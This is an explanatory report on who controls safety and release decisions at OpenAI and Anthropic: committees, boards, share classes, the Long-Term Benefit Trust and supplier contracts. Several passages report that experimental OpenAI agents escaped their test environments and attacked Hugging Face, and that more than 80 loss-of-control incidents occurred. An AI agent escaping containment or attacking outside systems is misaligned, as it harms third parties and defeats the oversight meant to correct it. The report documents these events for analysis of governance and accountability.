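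The memorandum describes the committee's power in two ways that may not be equivalent. One paragraph gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, while another gives it authority to require a halt. The company could not release a model without the committee's knowledge if it needed approval, but it could if the committee had to step in to stop a release. A separate contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to settle the details. OpenAI had to give that contract to Bonta but has not published it.

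### How a release decision travels

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the danger and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can still require more safeguards or stop the release.

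| Step | Who acts | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI's staff and any invited evaluators | Usually nothing until OpenAI publishes results with the model |
| Risk assessment | Safety Advisory Group | At most a summary, after the decision |
| Decision to release | Altman or his designate | The launch, if there is one |
| Board-level review | Safety and Security Committee | Almost nothing as it happens |
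| Outcome | OpenAI | A release is public, but a delay shows only if OpenAI had announced a date |

Most of what outsiders know about the fourth step comes from Musk's lawsuit. In May 2026 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for more information before a "final review" had held up a model many other times. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back.

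Kolter's account of two formal delays is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. The mention of a final review also suggests that the committee normally sees a model before its release, so "approval right" would be a better description of its power. But it is hard to predict how often the committee will delay a release without knowing how many models it has reviewed. Two delays would be a fifth of ten reviews but only a twentieth of forty. We also can't tell from Kolter's account which models were delayed, for how long, or whether Altman would have held them back anyway.

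The published rules are also out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, the framework left out the committee's power to stop a release. Someone who relied on it would miss one of the parties that can block a release.

The power to halt a release may also come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 about 700 experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them, so there was no release to halt. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded better containment beforehand, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier failures.

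### Nine directors with two jobs

Critics mainly object that largely the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review a year after the deal, counts nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on the company's board and calls this a structural conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

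On safety issues, directors who sit on both boards have the same legal duty in either role, which is to put the mission first. The overlap does more harm by letting the people who might classify a decision as commercial be the same people who would otherwise have to review it as a safety matter, so nobody independently reviews the decision.

Some directors also have money at stake. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's board must be independent, but under the memorandum the board itself decides which directors qualify.

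The first safeguard is Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors get. The second is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He may attend the company's board meetings but has no vote there. His appointment met a requirement for a second Foundation-only director within a year, about six weeks before the deadline.

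The appointment lets two people with safety expertise and no seat on the company's board see what the company's directors see, and raise an alarm before a decision is final. This access is probably worth more than two extra votes held by people who depended on Altman for information. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum. That is fair as a count of seats, since two directors out of 11 cannot outvote the other nine, but it undervalues the access.

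It is less clear whether Kolter and Christiano have enough help. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". The memorandum requires the company to supply the resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A committee without staff would therefore be largely the Foundation's own choice, but the *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

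Some of these critics have an interest in the outcome. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the September review by Not For Private Gain, also represents the plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against OpenAI and four other developers. The testimony and contract terms that the review cites are easy to check, but its conclusions about OpenAI's compliance come from an opponent of the company.

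### What the attorneys general can enforce

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a cut to the Class N rights. This notice gives him time to object or sue but does not give him a veto. He also gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

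The memorandum sets no fines, and it does not let Bonta halt a release himself. He could ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep a committee with the promised powers. But it would be much harder to argue that the committee had broken the agreement by reviewing a dangerous model and allowing its release.

In Delaware, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She too gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

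On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, in California's biggest case against OpenAI so far. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta can use against any company, whoever controls it. The introduction does not mention the memorandum. The case therefore does not seem to rest on that agreement, although it could still come up as evidence.

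California is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total just $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the orders would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

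The suit is also evidence of how little outsiders can see. The memorandum entitles the California Attorney General's Office to quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI staff and timely information about the company's operations, which is more formal access than most outsiders have. Yet the office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said, however, that the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports on the incident, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

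California can also use SB 53, its law on frontier AI, to penalise developers that break their own published safety plans. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had done so when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. Here too, the case would depend on what the company did, regardless of the Foundation's rights.

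### The share filing

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe who controls it. OpenAI submitted its IPO paperwork to regulators confidentially on 8 June 2026 (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). In September, it ruled out listing that year (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027. At that point, there was still no sign of a public version of the filing.

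### What remains unknown

- Which decisions OpenAI treats as "safety and security issues", and who settles a borderline case.
- Whether a model can go out if the committee does nothing. The contract that should answer this is with California's attorney general.
- The full extent of the committee's authority. The nonprofit's board defined it in a resolution of September 2024, and the memorandum quotes only part of that resolution.
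- Which models the committee delayed, why, and how many it has reviewed in total.
- What staff and computing resources the company provides for oversight under its support agreement with the Foundation.
- Whether the committee knew before July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environments.
- Whether the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the share sale unchanged.
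- What profit caps the later investors had, and so how much future income the charity gave up when the caps went.

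## What did Anthropic's share filing reveal that outsiders could not find out before?

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its share filing, while OpenAI was still keeping its own confidential. The filing showed who would hold which votes once Anthropic listed its shares, and it included the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Outsiders had been trying for more than two years to find out who could overrule the Trust. The best available answer before the filing was a large majority of investors, but now it is probably the founders and employees acting together. The filing revealed much less about who would decide whether to release a dangerous model.

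### The Trust as Anthropic announced it

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which pursues an aim instead of supporting named beneficiaries. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

Anthropic said in its original announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the Trust could give the company's leaders a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. This power is indirect. Trustees choose the directors, who supervise managers, but trustees don't vote on models. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic described the Trust more broadly, as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

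The Trust was not designed to put safety above profit in every case. Its advisers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders believed safety and commercial success went together. The trustees' legal aims match the three interests that Anthropic's directors must balance, including stockholders' returns, so a trustee who tolerated a risky release for commercial reasons would not necessarily break any rule.

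The Trust gained its power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. It would get a second seat in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, expected the third seat by November 2024, two and a half years early. The board later grew to seven, and Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust gained the right to elect four of the seven in February 2026.

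Fried and Reiter recount that the advisers also described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as Anthropic's technology grew more powerful. But the advisers did not say how large it had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust would survive a serious dispute with investors.

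### What outsiders could reconstruct

Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He then obtained the company's charter, including past versions, from the State of Delaware.

The charter supplied some of the missing numbers on how the Trust's rights could be changed. By March 2025, it allowed two ways to do so. One required the agreement of holders of 85% of the voting stock. The other required the agreement of holders of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock is the kind that venture investors usually buy.) The 2024 version also required the approval of 75% of the directors, which means four on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of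 those three would have had to agree to weaken the Trust's rights.

Stein-Perlman could not tell which investors' votes made up these percentages. Some of the Series C shares, from a later funding round, carried votes and others did not, and public documents did not show which investors held which. This missing information could have reversed a forecast of whether the founders could block an 85% majority on their own. The seven founders each owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic in early 2026, or about 13% in total. If every share had carried a vote, that would not have been enough to block the majority. If a quarter of the shares had no votes, the founders would have held about 17% of the votes and could have blocked it.

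The charter was also only part of the arrangement. The trust agreement, a separate contract, was not public, and Stein-Perlman suspected that it gave stockholders most of their power over the Trust.

Even the public documents were hard to find. Anyone could have read them for a modest fee, but an assessor had to know that they existed. One reader paid $60 for a copy of the March 2025 charter. In Willison (2026), a blog post, a software developer describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about the company's mission statements. Claude searched the web and found a folder of charters that Stein-Perlman had shared.

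By May 2026 Fried and Reiter had the latest charter and still described the majority needed to end the Trust as "unspecified". The Financial Times later reported a threshold of 85%, but that figure had been in the charter since at least 2024. It also may not be the majority needed to end the Trust, because the charter's thresholds applied to changes in the charter, and the trust agreement could have set a different majority for changing the Trust itself.

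Fried and Reiter also found that the Trust's four directors might not be able to act alone. Under the charter, some board decisions could require either the consent of a director chosen by investors or the votes of at least 61% of the directors. Four out of seven is 57%, so the Trust's directors would need a fifth vote. (Their earlier majority, three out of five, also falls just short.) An investors' rights agreement listed the decisions covered by this rule, but it was not public. The list might have been limited to a few financial matters, or it might have included dismissing the chief executive. Fried and Reiter warned that, in the worst case, the Trust's majority could block major decisions but not make any.

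The documents were confusing enough that Fried and Reiter described the Trust's vetoes inconsistently. In their main text, the Trust has no veto over a change in Anthropic's stated public benefit, but their table comparing Anthropic with OpenAI lists one.

### Which directors did the Trust choose?

Outsiders disagreed about which directors the Trust had elected. Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, along with Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer known as loops (2026), listed Amodei among the directors elected by ordinary shareholders and put Chris Liddell on the Trust's list instead. Anthropic had not said who chose Liddell when it announced his appointment, so loops worked it out by elimination.

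Which account is right could matter in a close vote. If Fried and Reiter were right, one of the four directors chosen by the Trust was a senior manager and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A proposal to hold back a model against his wishes would then have needed either her support or that of a director the Trust had not chosen. If loops was right, the Trust had chosen only outsiders.

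A vacancy probably mattered more than this disagreement. Kreps, who had been on the Trust's side of the board, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported on 7 October that the Trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter, the chief executive can break a tie with an extra vote, unless he has a conflict of interest. For about five months, an assessor who relied on the well-known figure of four seats out of seven would have been wrong about who would win a split vote, although both the resignation and the tie-breaking rule were public.

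The Trust had been slow to fill positions before. In 2024, months after two of its original trustees left, it had still not replaced them. One of the two was Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

Four days before Anthropic's filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the Trust opaque. It also said the Trust could stop company decisions. A full set of four loyal directors could do so, but Fried and Reiter had found no general veto for the trustees themselves.

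### The five share classes

Investors who bought Anthropic's stock at the listing received Class A shares, which carry one vote each. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each. Together, the Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, however many there are. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the result of any shareholder vote.

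The remaining 50.1% belongs to **Class F**, a single share held by Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders. The share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic can't dilute its votes by issuing more stock. According to Anthropic's registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), Founder LLC can vote the share on everything that goes to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose.

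The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, these shares are roughly 10% of the company. About a third of the company's stock, including Amazon's and Google's, has no vote, so the founders own at least 15% of Class A. This adds about 7 percentage points to their 50.1% of the general vote, bringing it to about 57%. Their control wedge is therefore about 47 points.

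Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all do, their combined stake would fall to about 2%, but they would keep the Class F share. The multiplier in Bebchuk and colleagues' formula, which is 9 for a controller with a tenth of the equity, would rise to 49. Outsiders could then infer very little about how the founders would vote from their financial interests. That might be good for safety, since founders with less money at stake would lose less from a delay, but forecasts would depend much more on the founders' personal views.

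**Class T** also consists of one share, which the Trust holds. The share lets the Trust elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. It carries no economic rights and never expires. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, as Zinner reports from the final prospectus.

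When Anthropic filed, the trustees were Bernanke, the health charity executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Of the original five, only Shah remained. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since all four have experience that would help in a crisis but none built a career in AI safety. They will probably depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model is.

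According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as its second author, so this detail is worth checking against the prospectus. If someone independent of the Trust must give that approval, the Trust can fill only three seats on its own, as many as the founders can, and the seventh director could decide every dispute between them.

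**Class E** shares belong to employees other than the co-founders. They have no economic rights, and Anthropic says on the cover of its filing that they vote only on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents attached to the filing, that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival.

**Class N** shares pay out on the same terms as Class A, but their holders, mainly business partners, can vote them only where the law requires it. Shares sold to an unaffiliated buyer generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but those votes come out of the 49.9% Class A already has. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds almost 850 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company.

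### If the founders disagree or leave

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how the Class F share votes. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore control most of the general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

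If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes the way the Class A votes split. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, the Class F share follows them and the merger passes. This is the main exception to Anthropic's warning that Class A holders can't affect the result. It should be rare, because seven founders can't tie unless one of them abstains or has left.

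Rijo reports that two irrevocable proxies let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities. Those votes hardly matter as long as four founders agree. In a deadlock, however, under the rule they would count towards the result that the founders' share has to follow, and Amodei would be one of the people in the dispute.

The Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the share keeps the same voting power as members leave, so if only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. After the share lapsed, the Class A holders would elect the three directors the founders now choose, and the Trust would still choose its four. Mowshowitz therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

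### Who can now amend or end the Trust?

Before the listing, the charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. Its procedure for turning the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. In October, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and called on Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic published the agreement less than three weeks later, as Exhibit 99.1 to its filing.

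Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing within two days of its appearance, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The filing's cover neither confirms nor contradicts this. But the share classes allow a rough test, because only under some voting rules would the founders need the employees' votes and no one else's.

The founders have about 57% of the general vote, so they could end the Trust without the employees if that required only a simple majority. If the old 85% requirement still applied to the general vote, the founders would need another 28 of the 43 percentage points held by everyone else. Employees could supply that only if they owned about two-thirds of the remaining Class A shares, which is unlikely at a company that has raised more than $100 billion from investors.

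Mowshowitz's reading works best if the founders' share and the employees' shares vote as separate groups. Separate voting would also explain why Class E exists. Employees with Class A shares can already vote on general matters, so Anthropic must have created Class E, which has no economic value and very few votes, for some special purpose. The most obvious one is protecting or overruling the Trust.

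So Mowshowitz is probably right, although this is an inference from how the share classes fit together. The amendment clause in the trust agreement should show the exact majority required, and whether founders and employees can end the Trust outright or only change its powers. That difference matters to a forecaster because a group that can abolish the Trust can threaten to do so over a single decision, while one that can only rewrite the rules for appointing trustees would take much longer to get its way.

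Anthropic's founders draw their power from a combination of managing the company, electing three of its seven directors through the Class F share and, if the employees agree, being able to overrule the Trust, which elects the rest. Mowshowitz also claims that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, which goes too far if it means that the share alone gives them control. Zinner stresses that the listing did not replace the Trust's majority on the board.

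Fried and Reiter expected fear of removal by investors to keep the Trust's directors from going too far. If Mowshowitz is right, the directors now have much less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the founders and staff. If the directors wanted to hold back a model for a year, at great cost, investors who objected could sell their shares or complain, but they couldn't remove the trustees. Founders who objected would need to win over the employees, who may own valuable shares but may also include many of the people most worried about the model.

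OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would also have a formal vote, but those who left for a competitor would lose it. A forecaster predicting a dispute over the Trust should therefore pay close attention to staff opinion, which no ownership document can show.

### Which disclosures should change a forecast?

Some of the new terms did not exist in 2024, so no disclosure rule could have revealed them to Stein-Perlman then. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the filing that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. Anthropic issued the Class F share just before the sale closed and authorised Class E when it closed.

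Anthropic could have published the trust agreement at any time since 2023. Even with the version in the filing, outsiders may still not know what they had been asking, which is what majority of investors could have ended the Trust in 2024. If employees now vote on the Trust through Class E, Anthropic must have changed the rules for the listing, and the filed version may not include the earlier ones.

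| Question | Earlier belief | Later disclosure | Should a prediction change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the Trust? | An unspecified supermajority of stockholders | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Yes. A delay that investors hate is safer than it seemed, but one that the founders oppose is at more risk |
| How many votes do the founders have? | As many as their ordinary shares carry | 50.1% of the general vote, plus their Class A votes | Yes for mergers and takeovers, but hardly at all for a model launch |
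| How many directors does the Trust elect? | Four of seven | Four of seven, with an additional approval for one seat | Slightly, depending on who gives the approval |
| Can the Trust's directors act alone? | Perhaps not, because some decisions needed 61% of the board | The charter had dropped this rule by September, and Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement in October | Yes, if that agreement contains no similar rule |
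| Who elects the other three directors? | Common stockholders elect two and preferred stockholders one | The general vote elects all three, so the founders control them | A little. Venture investors lose their guaranteed seat |
| Who chooses the trustees? | The trustees, perhaps under secret rules | The trustees, by majority vote after notifying a board committee | No |

The changes mostly concern what would happen in an open conflict. Nearly all of them are irrelevant to an assessor who only wants to know whether Anthropic will publish its next safety report on time.

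The filing's most useful disclosure for predicting Anthropic's everyday decisions may have been about its strategy rather than its shares. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but will not slow down on its own, because it thinks slowing down helps only if the whole industry does it. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve itself. From this alone, a forecaster would predict few unilateral pauses, whoever held the votes. That supports the view that competition and leaders' beliefs matter more than ownership, though a company's stated intentions are weaker evidence than its conduct.

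### Who decides on a dangerous release?

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a finished model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and its managers still want to release it with safeguards that some staff consider too weak. Several groups could affect whether the model is released, but it is unclear whether the managers have to consult any of the others.

The general shareholder vote would have almost no bearing on the release, because shareholders elect directors and approve major transactions but don't normally vote on products. The founders would influence the release mainly as managers, and the Class F share would matter only if the dispute grew into a fight over board seats.

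Anthropic's board has the authority to stop the managers, but Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, had seen no explicit rule that reserves such a decision for the board. Fried and Reiter note that the charter gives directors no special instructions for safety and security issues, so they keep the ordinary discretion of a public benefit corporation's directors. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission on such issues.

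The result could then depend on a single seat. If the Trust's four directors all favour a delay and the other three oppose it, the board votes 4–3 to delay the release. If the director whose seat needs an additional approval votes with the managers instead, the board votes 4–3 to go ahead. If one of the Trust's seats is vacant, as one was in the summer of 2026, the vote is tied 3–3. Under the September charter, Dario Amodei would have broken that tie, and a forecaster would need to know whether that rule still applied after the listing.

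The trustees could replace a director whose vote they disagreed with, but only if they found out about the decision. According to loops, the September charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A normal launch would probably not count as a transfer, because customers use the model on computers that Anthropic controls and never receive a copy. The notice requirement therefore would not guarantee that the trustees heard about a risky launch, though a director or Anthropic's staff might tell them.

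Even trustees who knew about the problem might act too slowly. Before the launch, they would have to agree, find a willing replacement, and seat the new director. The Trust took at least five months to fill the seat that Kreps left. It could act faster in an emergency, but a forecaster should put more weight on the directors already in place than on the Trust's power to change them.

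## What influence do cloud providers and chip makers have beyond their votes?

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their non-voting Class N shares give them almost no say in its elections. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2025 without ever appointing one of its directors. These companies also supply computers that the developers need, and their contracts can give them influence beyond their votes. Regulators have found a lot of this influence in commercial matters. There is very little public evidence that a supplier has changed a safety decision, but many of the contract terms that would show whether a supplier could do so are secret.

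### How a contract can move a release date

A supplier can affect a release by changing how much a delay would cost the developer, or by controlling something the developer needs for the launch. In the table, a milestone is a target the developer must meet to receive more funding, and a convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares.

| Contract term | How it could hasten a release | How it could delay one | What outsiders can see |
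|---|---|---|---|
| Funding at milestones | A new model helps the developer reach a revenue target | A missed target leaves less money for the launch | Anthropic's totals, but not the targets |
| Convertible notes | The developer wants a high valuation before the loan converts | The lender demands repayment after a breach | Amounts, but not always the conversion price |
| Reserved computing capacity | The developer needs sales to pay for it | The supplier delivers late | Anthropic's minimum payments, and much less about OpenAI's |
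| Termination clause | The supplier threatens to leave a developer that grows too slowly | The supplier withdraws its computers | Anthropic's main exit rights |
| Exclusive or equal sales rights | The supplier presses for a product to sell | The developer waits until the supplier's cloud is ready | Mostly what the companies choose to announce |
| Information or consultation rights | A supplier that hears of a delay argues against it | A supplier that hears of a launch objects | Almost nothing |

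The conditions on funding can matter more than the amount. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so holding back a popular model could cost Anthropic money from Google as well as from customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so holding back a model would not cut off that credit. A forecaster who knew only that both companies offered "conditional funding" would wrongly expect the same pressure from each.

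Sales rights can affect a release more directly. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It reports that at least one of them effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. A developer under such a clause might have to delay a launch until its partner's engineers are ready. It might also struggle to limit a risky model to its own service, where it can watch users closely. The FTC did not name the partnership, so an outside assessor can't tell which developer's launches are affected.

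### Anthropic's suppliers

Court documents revealed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%, as Nolan (2026) reported in June in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Amazon did not disclose its percentage, and outsiders' estimates ranged from the mid to high teens. The final prospectus disclosed both figures in November. The table shows them as Zinner reports them, and the minimum computing bills that Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took from an amended version of the filing.

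| Supplier | Ownership | Contracts and conditional money |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of the stock | At least $110.0 billion of computing, and credit linked to Amazon's deliveries |
| Google | 13.4% of the stock | At least $121.3 billion of computing, and $10 billion of conditional financing |
| Microsoft | Promised $5 billion in late 2025 and bought shares at the listing | At least $44.9 billion of computing |
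| Nvidia | Promised $10 billion in late 2025 and bought shares at the listing | Chips, directly or through partners |
| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing | Leased equipment, with up to $42 billion of notes to cover the rent |
| AMD | Bought $2.5 billion of shares at the listing | Up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and installs its chips |

Amazon used to be a major lender to Anthropic as well as a shareholder. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its position at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, with $146.2 billion in convertible notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock. The notes became shares when Anthropic listed, so Amazon can no longer use them to demand repayment. Cape Fear Advisors also reports ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, but Amazon holds 14.6%. Either the cap leaves out some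 of Amazon's shares or Anthropic agreed to an exception, so an assessor should not assume that the cap limits Amazon's stake in practice.

Anthropic rents equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo found that a note normally carries 9% interest, compounded quarterly, but 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "Breach Period". If Anthropic left $1 billion of notes unpaid for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. The penalty gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with Broadcom, but it's small for a company that took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

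The computing commitments are much larger. A confidential draft of the filing seen by Reuters put them at $518 billion or more over a decade, with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October filing, and Zinner cites about $900 billion from the final prospectus. Anthropic owes the three big cloud providers minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. It can end those contracts if a provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

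Anthropic owes these bills whether or not it delays a model, so they add pressure to release quickly only if it needs the new model's revenue to pay them. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before the listing, which then brought in about $117 billion more. Anthropic could therefore pay a year of commitments without releasing anything new. It clearly could not do so for ten years, so the bills do press it to keep growing, but they affect the company's whole strategy more than whether one model comes out in March or June.

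The listing also weakened the pressure from conditional funding. Under their financing agreement, Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google then paid Anthropic $10 billion in cash for shares, and the amount still subject to conditions fell to $10 billion. AMD's purchase had a similar effect.

How strongly the remaining $10 billion discourages a delay depends on the revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out of the published contract. It also blacked out the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's funding. US rules allow a company to omit terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. A $10 billion condition may well be immaterial when valuing a company worth well over a trillion dollars, but it could still matter for predicting a three-month delay.

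The suppliers' own filings fill only some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared them with Anthropic's and found 18 relationships, of which both sides named only four. Google's parent, Alphabet, called Anthropic "a private company". The cloud provider Akamai disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus never mentioned. Suppliers tended to name Anthropic when the contract was large compared with their own revenue, so the biggest suppliers often disclosed the least. Anthropic's sections on major shareholders and related parties also left them out, because those sections cover owners with votes.

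### Microsoft and OpenAI

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's contracts because it has no public share filing. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI, and the cancellation terms for most of that value are undisclosed. The largest contracts are about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, was its only cloud provider for years, and received an exclusive licence to most of its technology. Days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". A licence like this can weaken a developer's power to hold back a model, because another company may have the right and the computers to release it.

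Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI hinted at this in 2019, when it said it would license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. It later explained on its website that the licence would not cover AGI and that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. Neither company published the contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the contract tied AGI to a financial test, a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. OpenAI's public definition concerned what the system could do, so an outsider who relied on it could have badly misjudged when Microsoft would lose access.

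While the exception lasted, the charity's directors could make an unusual threat: to declare AGI and so keep the most powerful model from Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The exception also gave Microsoft a strong reason to dispute such a declaration, and OpenAI a commercial reason to make one early.

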